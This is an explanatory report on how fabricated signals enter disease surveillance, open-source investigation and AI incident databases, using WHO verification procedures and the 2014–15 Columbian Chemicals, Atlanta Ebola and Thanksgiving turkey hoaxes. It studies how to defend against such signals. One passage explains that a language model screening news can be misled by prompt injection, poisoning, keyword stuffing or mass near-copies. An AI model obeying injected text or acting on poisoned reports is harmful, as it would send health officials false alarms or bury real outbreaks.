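# Keeping fabricated reports out of disease surveillance, open-source intelligence and AI incident monitoring

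## How early-warning systems work and how a false signal can enter them

An early-warning system uses people, rules and software to detect a dangerous event soon enough to act on it. Health agencies run such systems to catch disease outbreaks. Open-source investigators, such as the group Bellingcat, do comparable work on wars, disasters and crimes by analyzing publicly available posts, videos and satellite images, a practice called open-source intelligence (OSINT). Newer systems, such as the AI Incident Database, collect reports of cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or acted against the intentions of its user or developer.

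People who run early-warning systems in all three fields often first hear of an event, such as an outbreak or an AI failure, from someone with no duty to report it, such as a local journalist, a villager or someone posting anonymously. These reports are signals. A signal is a raw, unchecked report or data point that may indicate an event. Verification means finding out whether the event took place. Sometimes it did not, and a person or a machine made the signal up. Such a signal is fabricated, and it is also synthetic if an AI system generated it.

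### Why health agencies listen to rumours

Official disease reports pass from laboratories, doctors and members of the public to local officials, then to regional officials, the national ministry and finally the world bodies. Madoff and Brownstein, in *Rumors of Pandemic*, credit this system with capturing a great deal of information, but each step takes time, and a failure at any one can lose a report altogether. Both ran alternatives. Madoff edited ProMED, a moderated email list for outbreak news, and Brownstein directed HealthMap, which automatically gathers such news from the web and maps it.

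Their best-known case began with an email. On 10 February 2003, ProMED carried a query from a doctor, Stephen Cunnion, about a message he had received that morning. The sender had an acquaintance from a teachers' chat room who lived in Guangzhou, in southern China, and who reported that the hospitals there had closed and people were dying. Cunnion asked whether anyone knew anything about it. The disease proved to be SARS, a new and severe respiratory illness, and by March it had killed a patient in Canada. But the message was hearsay at several removes, with no diagnosis or named witness, so a hoax could have looked exactly the same.

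Governments may fail to report because they are unable or unwilling to, according to *Internet Event-Based Surveillance Training Module*, a course from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The 2026 Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo is an example of inability. Bagalwa and Banchereau (2026) reported in *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* that genetic sequencing put its start in February, but officials declared it only in mid-May, and clinicians had at first mistaken some of the cases for malaria or typhoid. By 23 September the country had counted 7,890 confirmed cases and 3,799 deaths, according to *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), a bulletin from the World Health Organization.

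The second problem is that countries have an incentive not to report outbreaks, because they can lose trade and visitors within days of announcing one. Think Global Health cites South Africa, which faced travel restrictions immediately after it reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus. *Concealing Disease*, a study of how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, found evidence that unwillingness to report contributes to delays, as does weak capacity. The International Health Regulations, revised in 2005, make some allowance for this. WHO may consider informal reports and media stories and then ask the country concerned to verify them, according to training slides from PAHO (2023), WHO's regional office for the Americas.

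A large share of first outbreak reports comes from unofficial sources. *Rumors of disease in the global village* (Grein, Kamara and colleagues, 2000) examined the 246 outbreaks that a WHO team reported to health professionals between July 1997 and July 1999. The team first learned of 71% of them from informal or unofficial sources, including the media, electronic discussion groups and aid organisations. *Survey of Text-based Epidemic Intelligence* (Joshi, Karimi and colleagues, 2019) cites a later estimate of more than 60%.

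These figures show where WHO first heard of an outbreak, but they do not measure how early it heard. Among outbreaks with a known starting date, the median delay between onset and first report was 18 days, and Grein and colleagues found it similar for official and unofficial sources. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, the two channels picked up signs of the disease at almost the same time. On 1 April, HealthMap flagged a Mexican news story about a strange respiratory outbreak in Veracruz, and on the same day a naval laboratory in San Diego found an influenza virus it could not subtype in a sample from a ten-year-old boy. Madoff and Brownstein concede that informal surveillance played a relatively minor part that time. Rumours are therefore useful mainly for catching outbreaks that the official reporting ladder would miss or hold back, and less for any general gain in speed.

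### Counting cases and watching for events

Routine case counting, or indicator-based surveillance, collects structured figures from known sources. At set intervals, clinics and laboratories report cases that fit a set definition, and analysts compare the totals with what is normal for the place and season. Event-based surveillance monitors news, messages and other unstructured reports for signs of an outbreak. WHO's *Early detection, assessment and response to acute public health events* (2014), a guide for health ministries, compares the two. A health worker who formally reports a rise in suspected cholera deaths, using facility records and the national case definition, contributes to indicator-based surveillance. A community leader who mentions that several adults in the village have died of watery diarrhoea contributes to event-based surveillance. Similarly, a central pharmacy's report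 that sales of malaria drugs have passed the normal level is indicator-based, while a single pharmacist's remark that the shop has run out is event-based.

Case counting is more credible, but it is often late, covers mainly known diseases, and depends on a working health service. Event-based surveillance does not need a working health service and can pick up an illness before anybody has named it, but almost anyone can contribute a signal, including someone who is lying.

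By the end of 2025, 120 countries and 30 organisations and networks were using WHO's Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS) system, according to WHO's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources*. The system takes in hundreds of thousands of articles a day from tens of thousands of public websites, according to a companion page, *Collaboration*.

### The five stages

WHO divides the work into five phases, which amount to collection, screening, verification, assessment and release. The same sequence fits open-source investigators and AI incident trackers, though they work with different materials.

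| Stage | Disease network | Open-source investigator | AI incident tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | News, mailing lists, hotlines, calls from clinics | Posts, videos, satellite pictures | News stories, user submissions, company disclosures |
| Screening | Set aside duplicates and ordinary seasonal illness | Set aside old or unrelated material | Set aside cases with no AI system or no harm |
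| Verification | Ask health authorities and other sources; test samples | Establish where and when someone took a picture; compare accounts | Trace the first account; ask the developer; look for logs |
| Assessment | Judge severity and the chance of spread | Judge how much the evidence supports | Judge the harm and the AI system's part in it |
| Release | Alert to partners or the public | Published finding | Public database entry |

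A false signal can enter or advance at each of these points. Collection is the most vulnerable, because a system that accepts only vetted contributors misses the reports it exists to catch.

Screening can let fabricated reports through because screeners select reports by whether they would matter if true. WHO recommends two steps: a first pass that removes duplicates and irrelevant items but keeps doubtful ones, then a selection by trained epidemiologists, who look for unusual events such as cases out of season, many cases in a small area over a short time, sick health workers, or a higher death rate than expected. A fabricated report written to fit these criteria will pass more easily than an honest but vague one. Vagueness is no sign of fabrication, because genuine early reports often mention only a "mysterious disease" or a number of deaths without a cause.

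The next stage, verification, should stop most false signals, and WHO wants staff to complete it within 24 hours. It fails when the checker relies on someone with a reason to lie, or on a second source that copied the first. Even when a check correctly confirms an event, some of the reported details can be false. A report of a real cluster of illness may include an invented death toll, which then distorts the assessment. Release adds another risk, because other outlets repeat what a trusted body publishes, and those repeats reach the collectors looking like new signals.

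### Why a sensitive system gathers so many false reports

Epidemiologists evaluate such a system with three measures. Sensitivity is the share of real events that the system flags. Specificity is the share of false signals that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged signals that are real.

Suppose a ministry receives 1,020 signals in a month, and 20 of them reflect real outbreaks. Its analysts can apply a strict rule or a loose one that flags anything remotely worrying.

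| | Loose rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real outbreaks flagged, of 20 | 18 | 12 |
| False signals flagged, of 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 99% |
| Positive predictive value | 18 of 118, or 15% | 12 of 22, or 55% |

Under the loose rule, more than five in six flagged signals are false, even though analysts correctly judge nine in ten real signals and nine in ten false ones. False signals outnumber real ones fifty to one, so the tenth that analysts misjudge still far outnumber the real signals. The strict rule produces a list with a much smaller share of false signals but misses eight outbreaks instead of two. WHO accepts the loose rule's tradeoff and calls the unfounded signals "the price to pay for having a sensitive system".

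Fabrication makes that trade-off worse. If someone adds another 1,000 false signals, as believable as the existing ones, the loose rule flags 200 false signals along with the 18 real outbreaks, and the positive predictive value drops to 8%. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but analysts have nearly twice as many flagged reports to check.

Nobody knows all the numbers in such a table. WHO notes that specificity usually cannot be calculated for event-based surveillance, because that would require a record of everything the screeners correctly discarded. Sensitivity is also hard to calculate, since the full count of real events includes those that produced no signal. Agencies do publish how much they screen and how many risks or events they identify. WHO/Europe's overview of the year, *2025* (2025), reports that the office analysed over 110,000 pieces of information between July and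 December and identified 35 new risks and 56 new events from them. Korea's disease control agency screened nearly 100,000 media articles between June and October 2023 and detected 425 events, according to the EIOS newsletter. Neither ratio is a positive predictive value, because many of the discarded items were presumably true but irrelevant, or repeated reports of the same outbreak.

### Kinds of false signal

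WHO asks staff to eliminate "hoaxes, false rumours, and artefacts" during verification. A check that detects one of these can be useless against another.

An honest error comes from someone who believes the report, or from a process that nobody intended to be misleading. For example, a nurse might misapply a case definition, or clinic attendance might jump because a drug is back in stock, which looks like an outbreak in the figures. Software also makes these errors. Madoff and Brownstein describe how HealthMap could file a football story about a "plague of cheating" under plague, or place an outbreak among guinea pigs in Guinea. Calling the original source or reading the original text usually clears up such errors.

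A rumour is a report that people pass along without knowing whether it is true. It may well be true, as the Guangzhou message was, but it is hard to find anyone who saw the reported event first-hand.

In a hoax, someone knowingly sends a false report for money, attention, politics or amusement. Going back to the original source does harm in this case, because the source will confirm the story.

State deception differs from a private hoax because the government can control the evidence. A government may invent an event abroad or deny a real one at home, and the denial is also a false signal. Denial undermines ordinary verification, which begins with calling the health authorities and searching for official information. When a government is hiding an outbreak, checkers need sources the government does not control, such as aid workers, travellers or a foreign laboratory.

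A fabricated report aimed at people has to be believable, so it might imitate a hospital memo, quote a doctor or show a photograph of a crowded ward. One aimed at a machine does not need to convince anyone. WHO explains that EIOS sorts articles by word rules in many languages and that its developers are adding language models, AI systems that read and write text, to search and summarise them. Someone who knows this can pack a page with the right disease names, or post many near-copies so that a count of articles appears to jump. Language models can also be attacked through prompt injection, which places text in a document so that the AI reading it treats it as an instruction, and through poisoning, which plants false material where an AI system will learn from it or look it up. The football story got into the plague file by accident, so getting a false report in deliberately should be easier.

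### Two ways to fail

A system can raise a false alarm or dismiss a real event as fake. Grein and colleagues say false alarms can lead to inappropriate responses, disruption of travel and trade, and economic loss to the countries concerned.

A true report can also be dismissed as false without anyone lying, for example when a test looks for the wrong virus. In Congo in 2026, early tests looked for the more common type of Ebola virus, while the outbreak came from the rare Bundibugyo type. Bagalwa and Banchereau count this among the causes of delay. They also describe misinformation in the region that Ebola is not real, which spreads the same mistake among the public. Fabricated reports add to the danger indirectly, because analysts who have fallen for several hoaxes have good reason to adopt a stricter rule for accepting reports, and a stricter rule discards more real outbreaks.

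False alarms are also easier to notice than wrongly dismissed reports, because they come to light when no outbreak follows. A wrongly dismissed report may leave only a closed file, so the published record probably understates this kind of failure. The WHO team of 1997–99 looked for both. It could not substantiate two of the 246 outbreaks it circulated. It also followed up 69 other reports without circulating them. Four of these proved unsubstantiated, including two of smallpox, a disease that no longer existed in nature, and the team never resolved another seven. When Grein and colleagues reassessed the 62 that the team had resolved, they found no outbreak of international importance among them. This is reassuring about the reports the team pursued, but those were only a small fraction of the reports it received, and the reassessment did not cover the rest.

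## How disease networks check an unofficial report

On 21 January 2004, Dow Jones International News reported that 500 chickens had died of no identified cause on a farm outside Phnom Penh, Cambodia. Eight days earlier, WHO had alerted the world to H5N1, a strain of bird flu that had infected people in neighbouring Vietnam. WHO had set up a procedure in early 1997 for signals from unofficial sources, such as this story. Grein and colleagues describe how the procedure, called outbreak verification, worked.

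### From a news story to a decision

The verification team first asked whether a report would matter internationally if it were true. Any one of four grounds was enough: serious or unexpectedly frequent illness and death, a chance of spread across borders, interference with travel or trade, or a likely need for outside help. Officers judged each case separately. Ebola and cholera almost always qualified, and other diseases did so only in some circumstances. Dead chickens near a bird flu outbreak would have qualified because of the risk to trade alone. In 2004 nobody had to make that judgement, because WHO's Western Pacific office followed up every H5N1 rumour it found. *Rumor Surveillance and Avian Influenza H5N1* (Samaan, Patel and colleagues, 2005) describes that work.

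Next, the team gathered background, such as how common the disease normally was in the area and what earlier outbreaks had looked like. It emailed this to a designated contact in the WHO regional office, who asked the country's health authorities to confirm the details, usually through WHO's representative in the country. The team could also ask organisations working locally, such as the Red Cross or Médecins Sans Frontières. That step was optional, but it was the main chance for someone outside the government to confirm or contradict the report.

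Laboratory testing was largely up to the country too, though WHO sometimes helped with the tests or with shipping samples. In Cambodia, it took three days to confirm that H5N1 had killed the birds.

The team then decided whether the event was an outbreak, meaning more cases than expected in that population over that period, and whether it still met the grounds for international importance. The first decision is hard where a disease is always present and nobody has established its normal level, because a dozen cholera cases might be an outbreak or the usual number for a week. Of the 69 reports that the team followed up in 1997–99 but did not circulate, it dropped 58 because they failed one of these two tests, so most of the 69 were about something real but minor.

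Confirmed events went to a public bulletin and to a restricted list for health professionals, which could also carry reports still being checked. The Cambodian finding led Thailand to ban Cambodian poultry the same day, Japan to supply an antiviral drug, and WHO to send protective equipment for the people culling birds within five kilometres of the farm.

By its own account, the 1997–99 team verified most reports within a few days, and important ones usually within 48 hours, and failed to substantiate only six of the 315 it followed up. That number was low in large part because the team chose to follow up only a small number of the reports it received. It also looked harder at some places than others. Almost half of the circulated outbreaks were in countries with complex emergencies, and only six events involved industrialised countries, because the team assumed that rich countries could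 deal with their own outbreaks.

Disease networks now rely even more on initial screening. In an average month, WHO staff scan 60,000 pieces of information, detect 1,000 relevant signals, highlight 40 for the emergency programme and record 35 new events (Hamblion 2023, *IHR Operational Processes*). Screeners therefore reject most items, true or false, on their own judgement, without asking a ministry about them.

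### Forty rumours about bird flu

In January 2004, WHO's Western Pacific office, which covered 37 nations, assigned one officer to find rumours of H5N1 and follow up each one until it was resolved. The officer read news sites and email discussion groups, talked to visiting journalists, regularly contacted WHO's country offices and laboratories, and used GPHIN, a Canadian system that continuously monitored more than 600 media sources and journals. For each rumour, the officer emailed or telephoned the WHO office in the country concerned, and that office asked the national health authorities. The authorities had to show WHO that they had investigated properly before anyone could close the rumour as correct or incorrect.

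Between 20 January and 26 February the officer logged 40 rumours, nine of which proved true. Nineteen came from the news media, 18 from WHO's own network, two from embassy staff and one from ProMED, which had taken it from the media. Samaan and colleagues do not give the share of true rumours for each source, but WHO's network passed on at least one false rumour, that 48 children in a Vietnamese province were sick with respiratory illness.

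What the rumour was about made a large difference:

| Rumour concerned | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| People | 1 | 23 | 4% |

Samaan and colleagues describe only one true rumour about people, which was that people in two provinces of Laos who had eaten chicken had died of natural causes.

In 2004, 31 of the 40 rumours were false, while six of the 315 reports in 1997–99 were unsubstantiated. The earlier team picked out a few reports that looked important, whereas the 2004 officer sought out every rumour about a single frightening disease in the weeks when anxiety about it was highest. Neither study records how many of the false reports were fabricated.

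There were fewer rumours after the first few weeks. Samaan and colleagues connect this with a rule that the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed in the 1940s, that the amount of rumour is roughly the importance of the subject multiplied by the uncertainty about it. H5N1 remained important, but people knew more about it. If they are right, publishing the result of a check settles the current rumour and also reduces later ones. When Reuters reported that four Vietnamese pigs had tested positive, WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization each publicised the finding that the pigs were not infected. Samaan and colleagues think that health authorities might otherwise have started investigating people with flu symptoms who had been near pigs.

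### Why a false rumour takes longer to settle

The office took an average of 2.7 days to confirm a true rumour (range 1 to 5) and 9.3 days to establish that a rumour was false (maximum 26). False rumours accounted for more than 90% of the total days that rumours stayed open.

Samaan and colleagues do not explain the difference, but much of it follows from the evidence needed to confirm or refute a rumour. One infected bird is enough to confirm a rumour of bird flu on a farm, but to refute it, investigators have to show that no bird there was infected or find what else killed the birds.

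Negative tests are also weaker evidence than positive ones. Suppose investigators think a rumour about one patient is as likely to be true as false. Their test detects the virus in 80% of infected patients and wrongly reports it in 1% of uninfected ones. One positive result raises the probability that the rumour is true to 99%. One negative result lowers it only to 17%, and a second, from a fresh sample, lowers it to 4% if the two tests fail for unrelated reasons. Repeating the early Ebola tests in Congo in 2026 would not have helped, because they looked for the wrong type of the virus.

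A specific rumour is also quicker to check. Officials ruled out the story about the 48 Vietnamese children in a day, the one about the pigs on the day it appeared, and a report of an infected German tourist in two days. In each case they knew whom or what to test. A rumour of deaths somewhere in a province gives them no such starting point. A wholly invented patient is harder still to rule out, because there is nobody to test. Investigators can only search the hospitals where the patient ought to be, and the evidence from not finding one builds up slowly.

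Human cases may take longer to investigate than animal ones, which could explain some of the gap. Eight of the nine true rumours were about animals, while 23 of the 31 false ones were about people. Samaan and colleagues do not separate the effect of a rumour being false from the effect of it being about people.

Few other measurements exist. *Rumor surveillance methods in outbreaks* (Salehinejad, Jangipour Afshar and Borhaninejad, 2021) searched four databases for studies that had used a rumour-tracking system in a real outbreak between 2000 and 2020. It found five, including the bird flu study. Average reporting times in these studies ranged from 3.8 to 10 days, and most of the systems relied on manual work or on people working with computers.

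### What a government owes WHO

The revised International Health Regulations have made both the request and the reply legal duties since 2007. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, amended the regulations again in 2024, and WHO lists the amended text as current since 19 September 2025. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) gives the wording of the amendments.

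Under Article 9, WHO must assess unofficial reports by established epidemiological principles and notify the state in which the event is supposedly happening. It must also try to get that state to verify the report before taking any action on it. WHO has to share the information with member states, and it may keep the source confidential only where it can justify doing so. This limit on confidentiality lets a government examine where a hoax about its country came from, but it could also discourage a hospital doctor from submitting a true report that the government would not welcome.

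Article 10 requires WHO to ask the state concerned to verify any report of what may be a public health emergency of international concern, meaning an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may call for a coordinated response. Within 24 hours, the state must reply or at least acknowledge the request, and send whatever public health information is available on the event. The 2024 amendments did not change this deadline. According to slides from PAHO (2023), which give the same deadline, the request travels through WHO's regional contact points and country offices, much as it did in 1997.

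A ministry that has not yet investigated can meet the deadline by acknowledging the request and sending what little information it has. Refuting a bird flu rumour took nine days on average, which the rules would allow as long as the first answer arrived on time.

Article 1 defines "verification" as a state providing WHO with information that confirms the status of an event in its own territory. This information usually settles whether the event took place, but a government's false denial can meet the legal definition while leaving WHO with the wrong answer. The duty to seek verification also applies only to reports from sources other than the state itself, so a government that notified WHO of an invented outbreak at home would not trigger it.

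### ProMED's moderators and EpiCore's volunteers

The networks outside WHO can ask someone other than a ministry to confirm a report. *Evaluation of the EpiCore outbreak verification system* (Lorthe, Pollack and colleagues, 2018) describes how two of them did so. ProMED, the mailing list that carried the Guangzhou query in 2003, then had 47 moderators around the world. These consultants, with expertise in fields such as infectious disease, virology, veterinary medicine and toxicology, read official notices, press stories, clinicians' messages and social media. When a moderator found a report that might matter but lacked confirmation, ProMED often published it as a request for information to all of its more than 87,000 subscribers. Up to 95% of these requests went unanswered.

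EpiCore was an attempt to put the question to fewer, better placed people. Its partners, who included ProMED's parent society and HealthMap, recruited health professionals as unpaid volunteers. An applicant had to meet at least two of five conditions:

- an advanced degree in public health or a related field
- a professional licence, for example as a doctor, nurse or vet
- three to five years of experience in human or animal health
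- a current post at a hospital, university, ministry or other health organisation
- completed training in field epidemiology

A programme manager checked each application, and accepted volunteers took about an hour of training. A moderator with a doubtful report could then select volunteers by country or by drawing a box on a map, and send them a question through a secure website.

Between March 2016 and September 2017, EpiCore trained 2,068 volunteers from 142 countries, and moderators sent them 759 requests. At least one volunteer answered 61% of these, and the median time to a first answer was six hours. Moderators judged 361 of the 790 individual responses useful. The answers fed into 194 ProMED posts, which Lorthe and colleagues sorted by what the answer had contributed:

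| Contribution to the post | Posts |
|---|---|
| Supported the report, with laboratory results or similar data | 99 |
| Added detail, such as the strain or the extent | 56 |
| Refuted the report, with a negative test or another diagnosis | 23 |
| Nothing new | 16 |

Fewer of these checks reached a firm answer than the response rate suggests. At most 122 of the 759 requests, about one in six, ended in support or refutation, and the number is lower if some requests drew more than one such post. But the network was quick when it reached the right person. After a report of suspected Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever in Pakistan, a volunteer there refuted the diagnosis in less than an hour. In another case, in a country that Lorthe and colleagues do not name, moderators asked more than 100 volunteers about a press report. Eight replied and confirmed the outbreak, and the inquiry also alerted a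 local government official who had not heard of it.

This vetting establishes who a volunteer is, but not whether a particular answer is true. Moderators saw a volunteer's identification number but not their name unless the volunteer chose to give it, so they could not easily judge how close the volunteer was to the patients. An impostor would have needed credentials that satisfied the programme manager, which is much harder than posting on a forum, but a qualified person who was mistaken or repeating gossip would have passed easily. After press reports of cholera in Zambia, one volunteer confirmed 11 cases within ten minutes and a second gave the same number the next day. The match is reassuring unless both took the number from the same source, such as a ministry bulletin.

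The volunteers were also closer to governments than the design might suggest. About 61% worked in the government sector, and some had misgivings about answering despite the promise of anonymity. Some hotspots for new diseases had few or no volunteers. Lorthe and colleagues say that EpiCore's answers do not count as verification in WHO's sense, which requires confirmation from the state.

### When the government denies the outbreak

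Governments may be tempted to deny an outbreak to avoid losses, which can be very large. *Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance* (Halliday, Daborn and colleagues, 2012) cites estimates that Nipah virus cost Malaysia 400 million dollars and SARS cost at least 50 billion dollars worldwide.

WHO's records do not show how often denial succeeds. WHO (2020) reviewed the 6,859 events its staff logged worldwide from 2001 to 2019. Staff had substantiated 67%, classed 16% as "no outbreak" because case numbers were within normal limits, and discarded 7% because they expected no international risk. Another 5%, or 341 events, were "unverifiable", meaning that the national authorities supplied no information despite WHO's best efforts.

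That last category counts requests that went unanswered. If a ministry replied promptly but falsely that case numbers were normal, staff who believed it would have filed the event under "no outbreak", along with honest mistakes and hoaxes. The regional figures are also incomplete, because the African office did not enter all of its verification requests, and untrue reports were the most likely to go unrecorded.

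When WHO doubts a denial, the Regulations give it several options, none of which amounts to a power to inspect.

WHO must offer to help the state assess the event, and may offer to support an on-site assessment. A government with nothing to hide has some reason to accept, because an outside team can confirm its account. A refusal is suspicious but proves little, because governments may also refuse out of pride or for political reasons.

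If the state refuses, Article 10 now provides that WHO "should" share what it knows with other states when the size of the risk justifies it, taking the refusing state's views into account. The word was "may" before the 2024 amendments. The change makes it harder for WHO to justify staying silent, though officials still decide whether the risk is large enough. It does not apply to every country, because eleven states rejected the amendments, according to *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO’s Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an article for the campaign group Third World Network.

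Evidence found abroad is harder for a government to suppress. Under Article 9, states must as far as practicable tell WHO within 24 hours when they find evidence of a risk outside their borders, such as an infected traveller or contaminated goods. A hospital in one country can therefore use a patient and a sample to contradict a ministry in another, but only after the disease has spread abroad.

The director-general can also declare an international emergency without the state's agreement. If the two do not agree within 48 hours, the decision goes through a procedure that involves an expert emergency committee. WHO may publish its own information about an event if other information is already public and people need an authoritative, independent account.

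None of this compels a government to tell the truth. In its review of the 2019 events, WHO acknowledged that there was no effective way to enforce the Regulations. WHO was still in a stronger position than its counterpart for animal health, then known as the OIE. Halliday and colleagues report that the OIE could not respond to an outbreak without official notification from a member state. Yet eight of the nine bird flu rumours that proved true in 2004 concerned animals.

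WHO must ask a government about an unofficial report before acting on it. Halliday and colleagues argue for asking first because rumours rarely contain the detail needed for an efficient response, and the harm from false ones falls mainly on poor countries that are least able to bear it. A government that can disprove a rumour quickly is also the best protection its people have against a hoax. The rule therefore protects both honest and dishonest governments.

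Samaan and colleagues suggest settling in advance what to do if "the response of the verifying authority lacks credibility", but they do not say what that should be. An obvious starting point would be to make the 1997 team's optional step routine, and to question aid organisations and clinicians whenever an authority denies a report without providing test results.

### Speed and staffing in 2025 and 2026

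Governments often miss the 24-hour deadline, and they did so before the recent budget cuts. In 2019, 88% of replies in WHO's European region came within 24 hours, but only 43% did in the Americas. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) reports that delays in verification continued in 2023. Governments may still answer after the deadline. PAHO (2024) reports that it asked governments in the Americas to verify 22 signals and obtained verification for 19.

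Ramakrishnan reports that WHO told the World Health Assembly it had sent 255 verification requests in 2025 and that states had answered 61% within a day. WHO assessed 472 events that year and substantiated 396. The 2019 figures cover single regions, so comparing them with the 61% does not show whether governments have become faster or slower. Ramakrishnan objects that WHO did not explain what became of the other requests, about 100. The health network Medicus Mundi International also asked the Assembly for the reasons behind the delays. The answer matters because a state that never replies may be concealing an outbreak, which is more serious than a reply that arrives on the third day.

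WHO is losing the people who send the requests and judge the replies. Its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told the Executive Board in February 2026 that funding cuts and the resulting staff losses had had significant consequences (UN News, 2026). In May, Sassmannshausen (2026), in *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts*, put the reduction at 9.4% of all staff by December 2025 and nearly a quarter by mid-2026. Ramakrishnan cites the committee that oversees WHO's emergencies work, which found that the workforce had shrunk by 23%. The committee also warned that the savings risked repeating mistakes made after the 2008 recession, when WHO gave its emergency teams a lower priority.

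WHO's contingency fund, which pays for the first days of an outbreak response, is also short of money. According to Sassmannshausen, it held less than $20 million in May, against a target of $100 million. Verification depends on this fund when a country can't collect samples or send them abroad. Most of the staff cuts came after the period the 61% covers, so their effect on checking will show only in the 2026 figures.

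## Past hoaxes and how they were exposed

Published counts of false rumours mix honest mistakes with inventions. In a few cases, though, investigators have shown that somebody made up a report, how it reached people, and who refuted it. Several of these hoaxes date from 2014 and 2015, when Ebola had spread from West Africa to a few patients in the United States. One was about a chemical accident, but the official who dealt with it had much the same problem as an epidemiologist with a rumour. He had an alarming message from an unknown sender and could not tell from the message whether anything had happened.

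### The Louisiana chemical plant

At about 8:30 a.m. on 11 September 2014, a resident of St. Mary Parish, Louisiana, phoned the parish's emergency director, Duval Arthur, about a text message. It warned of toxic fumes until 1:30 p.m., told people to take shelter, and referred them to local media and the website of "Columbia Chemical". Two more residents called about the same message. Arthur knew of no such company, though the parish had a carbon black plant called Columbian Chemicals. The reporter Adrian Chen reconstructed the episode in a 2015 article for *The New York Times Magazine*, which the website StopFake republished.

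The text messages were a small part of the hoax. Dozens of fake Twitter accounts posted hundreds of messages about an explosion at the plant, with a photograph of flames, a video supposedly from a petrol station's security camera, and a screenshot of CNN's home page carrying the story. The hoaxers had also built working copies of Louisiana newspaper and television station websites. In a YouTube video, a man filmed his own television, which showed masked fighters from the Islamic State group (ISIS) beside footage of an explosion.

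Gilad Lotan, a data scientist at Betaworks, traced the preparations in an analysis in Borthwick's *Media Hacking* (2015). Since 22 August, someone had been filling a Facebook page for a non-existent outlet, Louisiana News, with ordinary stories, and the page had gained some 6,000 likes. A new Wikipedia user made small edits to the articles on carbon black and on the plant's Indian parent company, then created an article about the explosion. That article cited the YouTube video and became the first result in a Google search. A reader who saw the tweets and searched Google could have found the Wikipedia article and then the video, and taken each as confirmation of the last, although the same people had made all three.

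Arthur asked his staff whether any of them had sent an alert, and none had. He then called the plant, which reported no problems. In St. Mary Now's *Organization in Russia indictments was linked to 2014 St. Mary alert hoax*, he said it took him about an hour to reach the plant and rule out a release. By Chen's account, the plant's owner issued a denial roughly two hours after the first text. Birla Carbon's *Statement on Hoax Regarding Toxic Gas Release* (2014) went beyond the text message and ruled out a gas release, an explosion "or any other incident" at the plant.

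A company's denial alone is not strong evidence, because companies have reasons to play down leaks, just as governments have reasons to deny outbreaks. Here a false denial could not have lasted, because the tweets described a blast heard from miles away, and the neighbours would have known whether it had happened. A quiet leak of an odourless gas would have been harder to rule out by telephone.

Accounts connected to the New Orleans newspaper *The Times-Picayune* also debunked the story on Twitter, and readers who reached the Wikipedia article from the tweets flagged it, so it was soon removed. But these refutations do not explain why the story failed to spread. Its Twitter hashtag never trended, even after the hoaxers brought in many Russian accounts to push it. Lotan attributes this to the fake accounts forming a cluster that hardly any real users followed.

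A monitoring system that counted messages would have classified the Columbian Chemicals hoax as a real disaster. *#ColumbianChemicals Hoax*, an analysis by Recorded Future, which sells such monitoring, recorded nearly 5,000 reports from nearly 1,000 authors and concedes that they looked genuine at a glance. The company looked for patterns that could have exposed the hoax. The posts addressed 267 different profiles, most often a business correspondent at Fox News and the former presidential candidate Ron Paul, with 46 posts each, but none addressed the parish sheriff or the governor of Louisiana. Recorded Future suggests that a hoaxer would avoid the people most likely to check.

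That is plausible, but the company tested its patterns on only one hoax and compared it mainly with the disclosure of a software flaw, a very different kind of event from an explosion. A hoaxer who knew of the test could also defeat it by sending the sheriff a few tweets. If the hoaxers did mean to keep the authorities out of it, they failed, because residents who received their text messages called the emergency office.

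### Ebola in Atlanta

On 13 December 2014, many of the same Twitter accounts began to post about an Ebola outbreak in Atlanta. As in Louisiana, they circulated fake news reports and a video, this time of a team in protective suits moving a patient from the airport. A truck in the car park carried the airport's logo, and Beyoncé's recent single "7/11" played in the background, which Chen thought was meant to show that the video was new. The hashtag trended briefly in Atlanta, whereas the Louisiana hashtag had never trended anywhere. On the same day, a different group of accounts spread an invented story that Atlanta police had shot dead an unarmed black woman.

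Anyone who examined the video closely would have found clues to its place and date, which the hoaxers had supplied. Even if the clues were accurate, they showed only that somebody had filmed people in protective suits in Atlanta that winter. Only a hospital or laboratory could have established whether the person on the stretcher had Ebola.

Chen does not name anyone who formally refuted the story or give a time for any refutation. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution later described the two December hoaxes as "largely forgotten within days", but this is weak evidence that the story was false, because people also forget true stories. A real Ebola patient would have had a hospital, a test result and a list of contacts for health officials to trace. None came to light, which is a stronger reason to disbelieve the story.

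Atlanta had already had one false Ebola alarm that year. At 4:41 p.m. on 10 August, a tweet from the Yahoo News account said that an estimated 145 people in the city had the disease. It disappeared about 20 minutes later, after hundreds of retweets, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Yahoo! News hack claims Atlanta Ebola outbreak* (2014). Few commenters seemed to believe it, and many guessed that someone had hacked the account. Checking the sender's reputation would not have helped, because the account was real. The false report also had some basis in fact, since two Americans with Ebola were in treatment at an Atlanta hospital.

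### A food poisoning outbreak with no patients

The following year's hoax was the closest to what a health department ordinarily handles. Just before Thanksgiving 2015, a user calling herself Alice Norton wrote on a cooking forum that a turkey had made her family ill. The website Proud to be Black then reported that 200 people in New York had gone to hospital with food poisoning from a Koch Turkey Farms bird bought at Walmart. Accounts linked to Russia posted at least 1,151 messages about it, and many real people apparently passed the warning on. Wikipedia briefly carried the story. Food Processing's *Before Meddling in U.S. Elections, the Russians Picked on Food* (2018) gives these details from a *Wall Street Journal* investigation.

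Health officials in New York and the US Department of Agriculture reported finding no such cases, according to Food Processing. Two hundred hospital visits in one city should leave records, so finding none is good evidence that the outbreak did not happen. The company also said that it did not sell turkeys to Walmart. Neither response required studying the posts. Food Processing does not give the date of the officials' search, so it is unclear whether they refuted the story while it was still circulating.

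### Tracing the hoaxes to St. Petersburg

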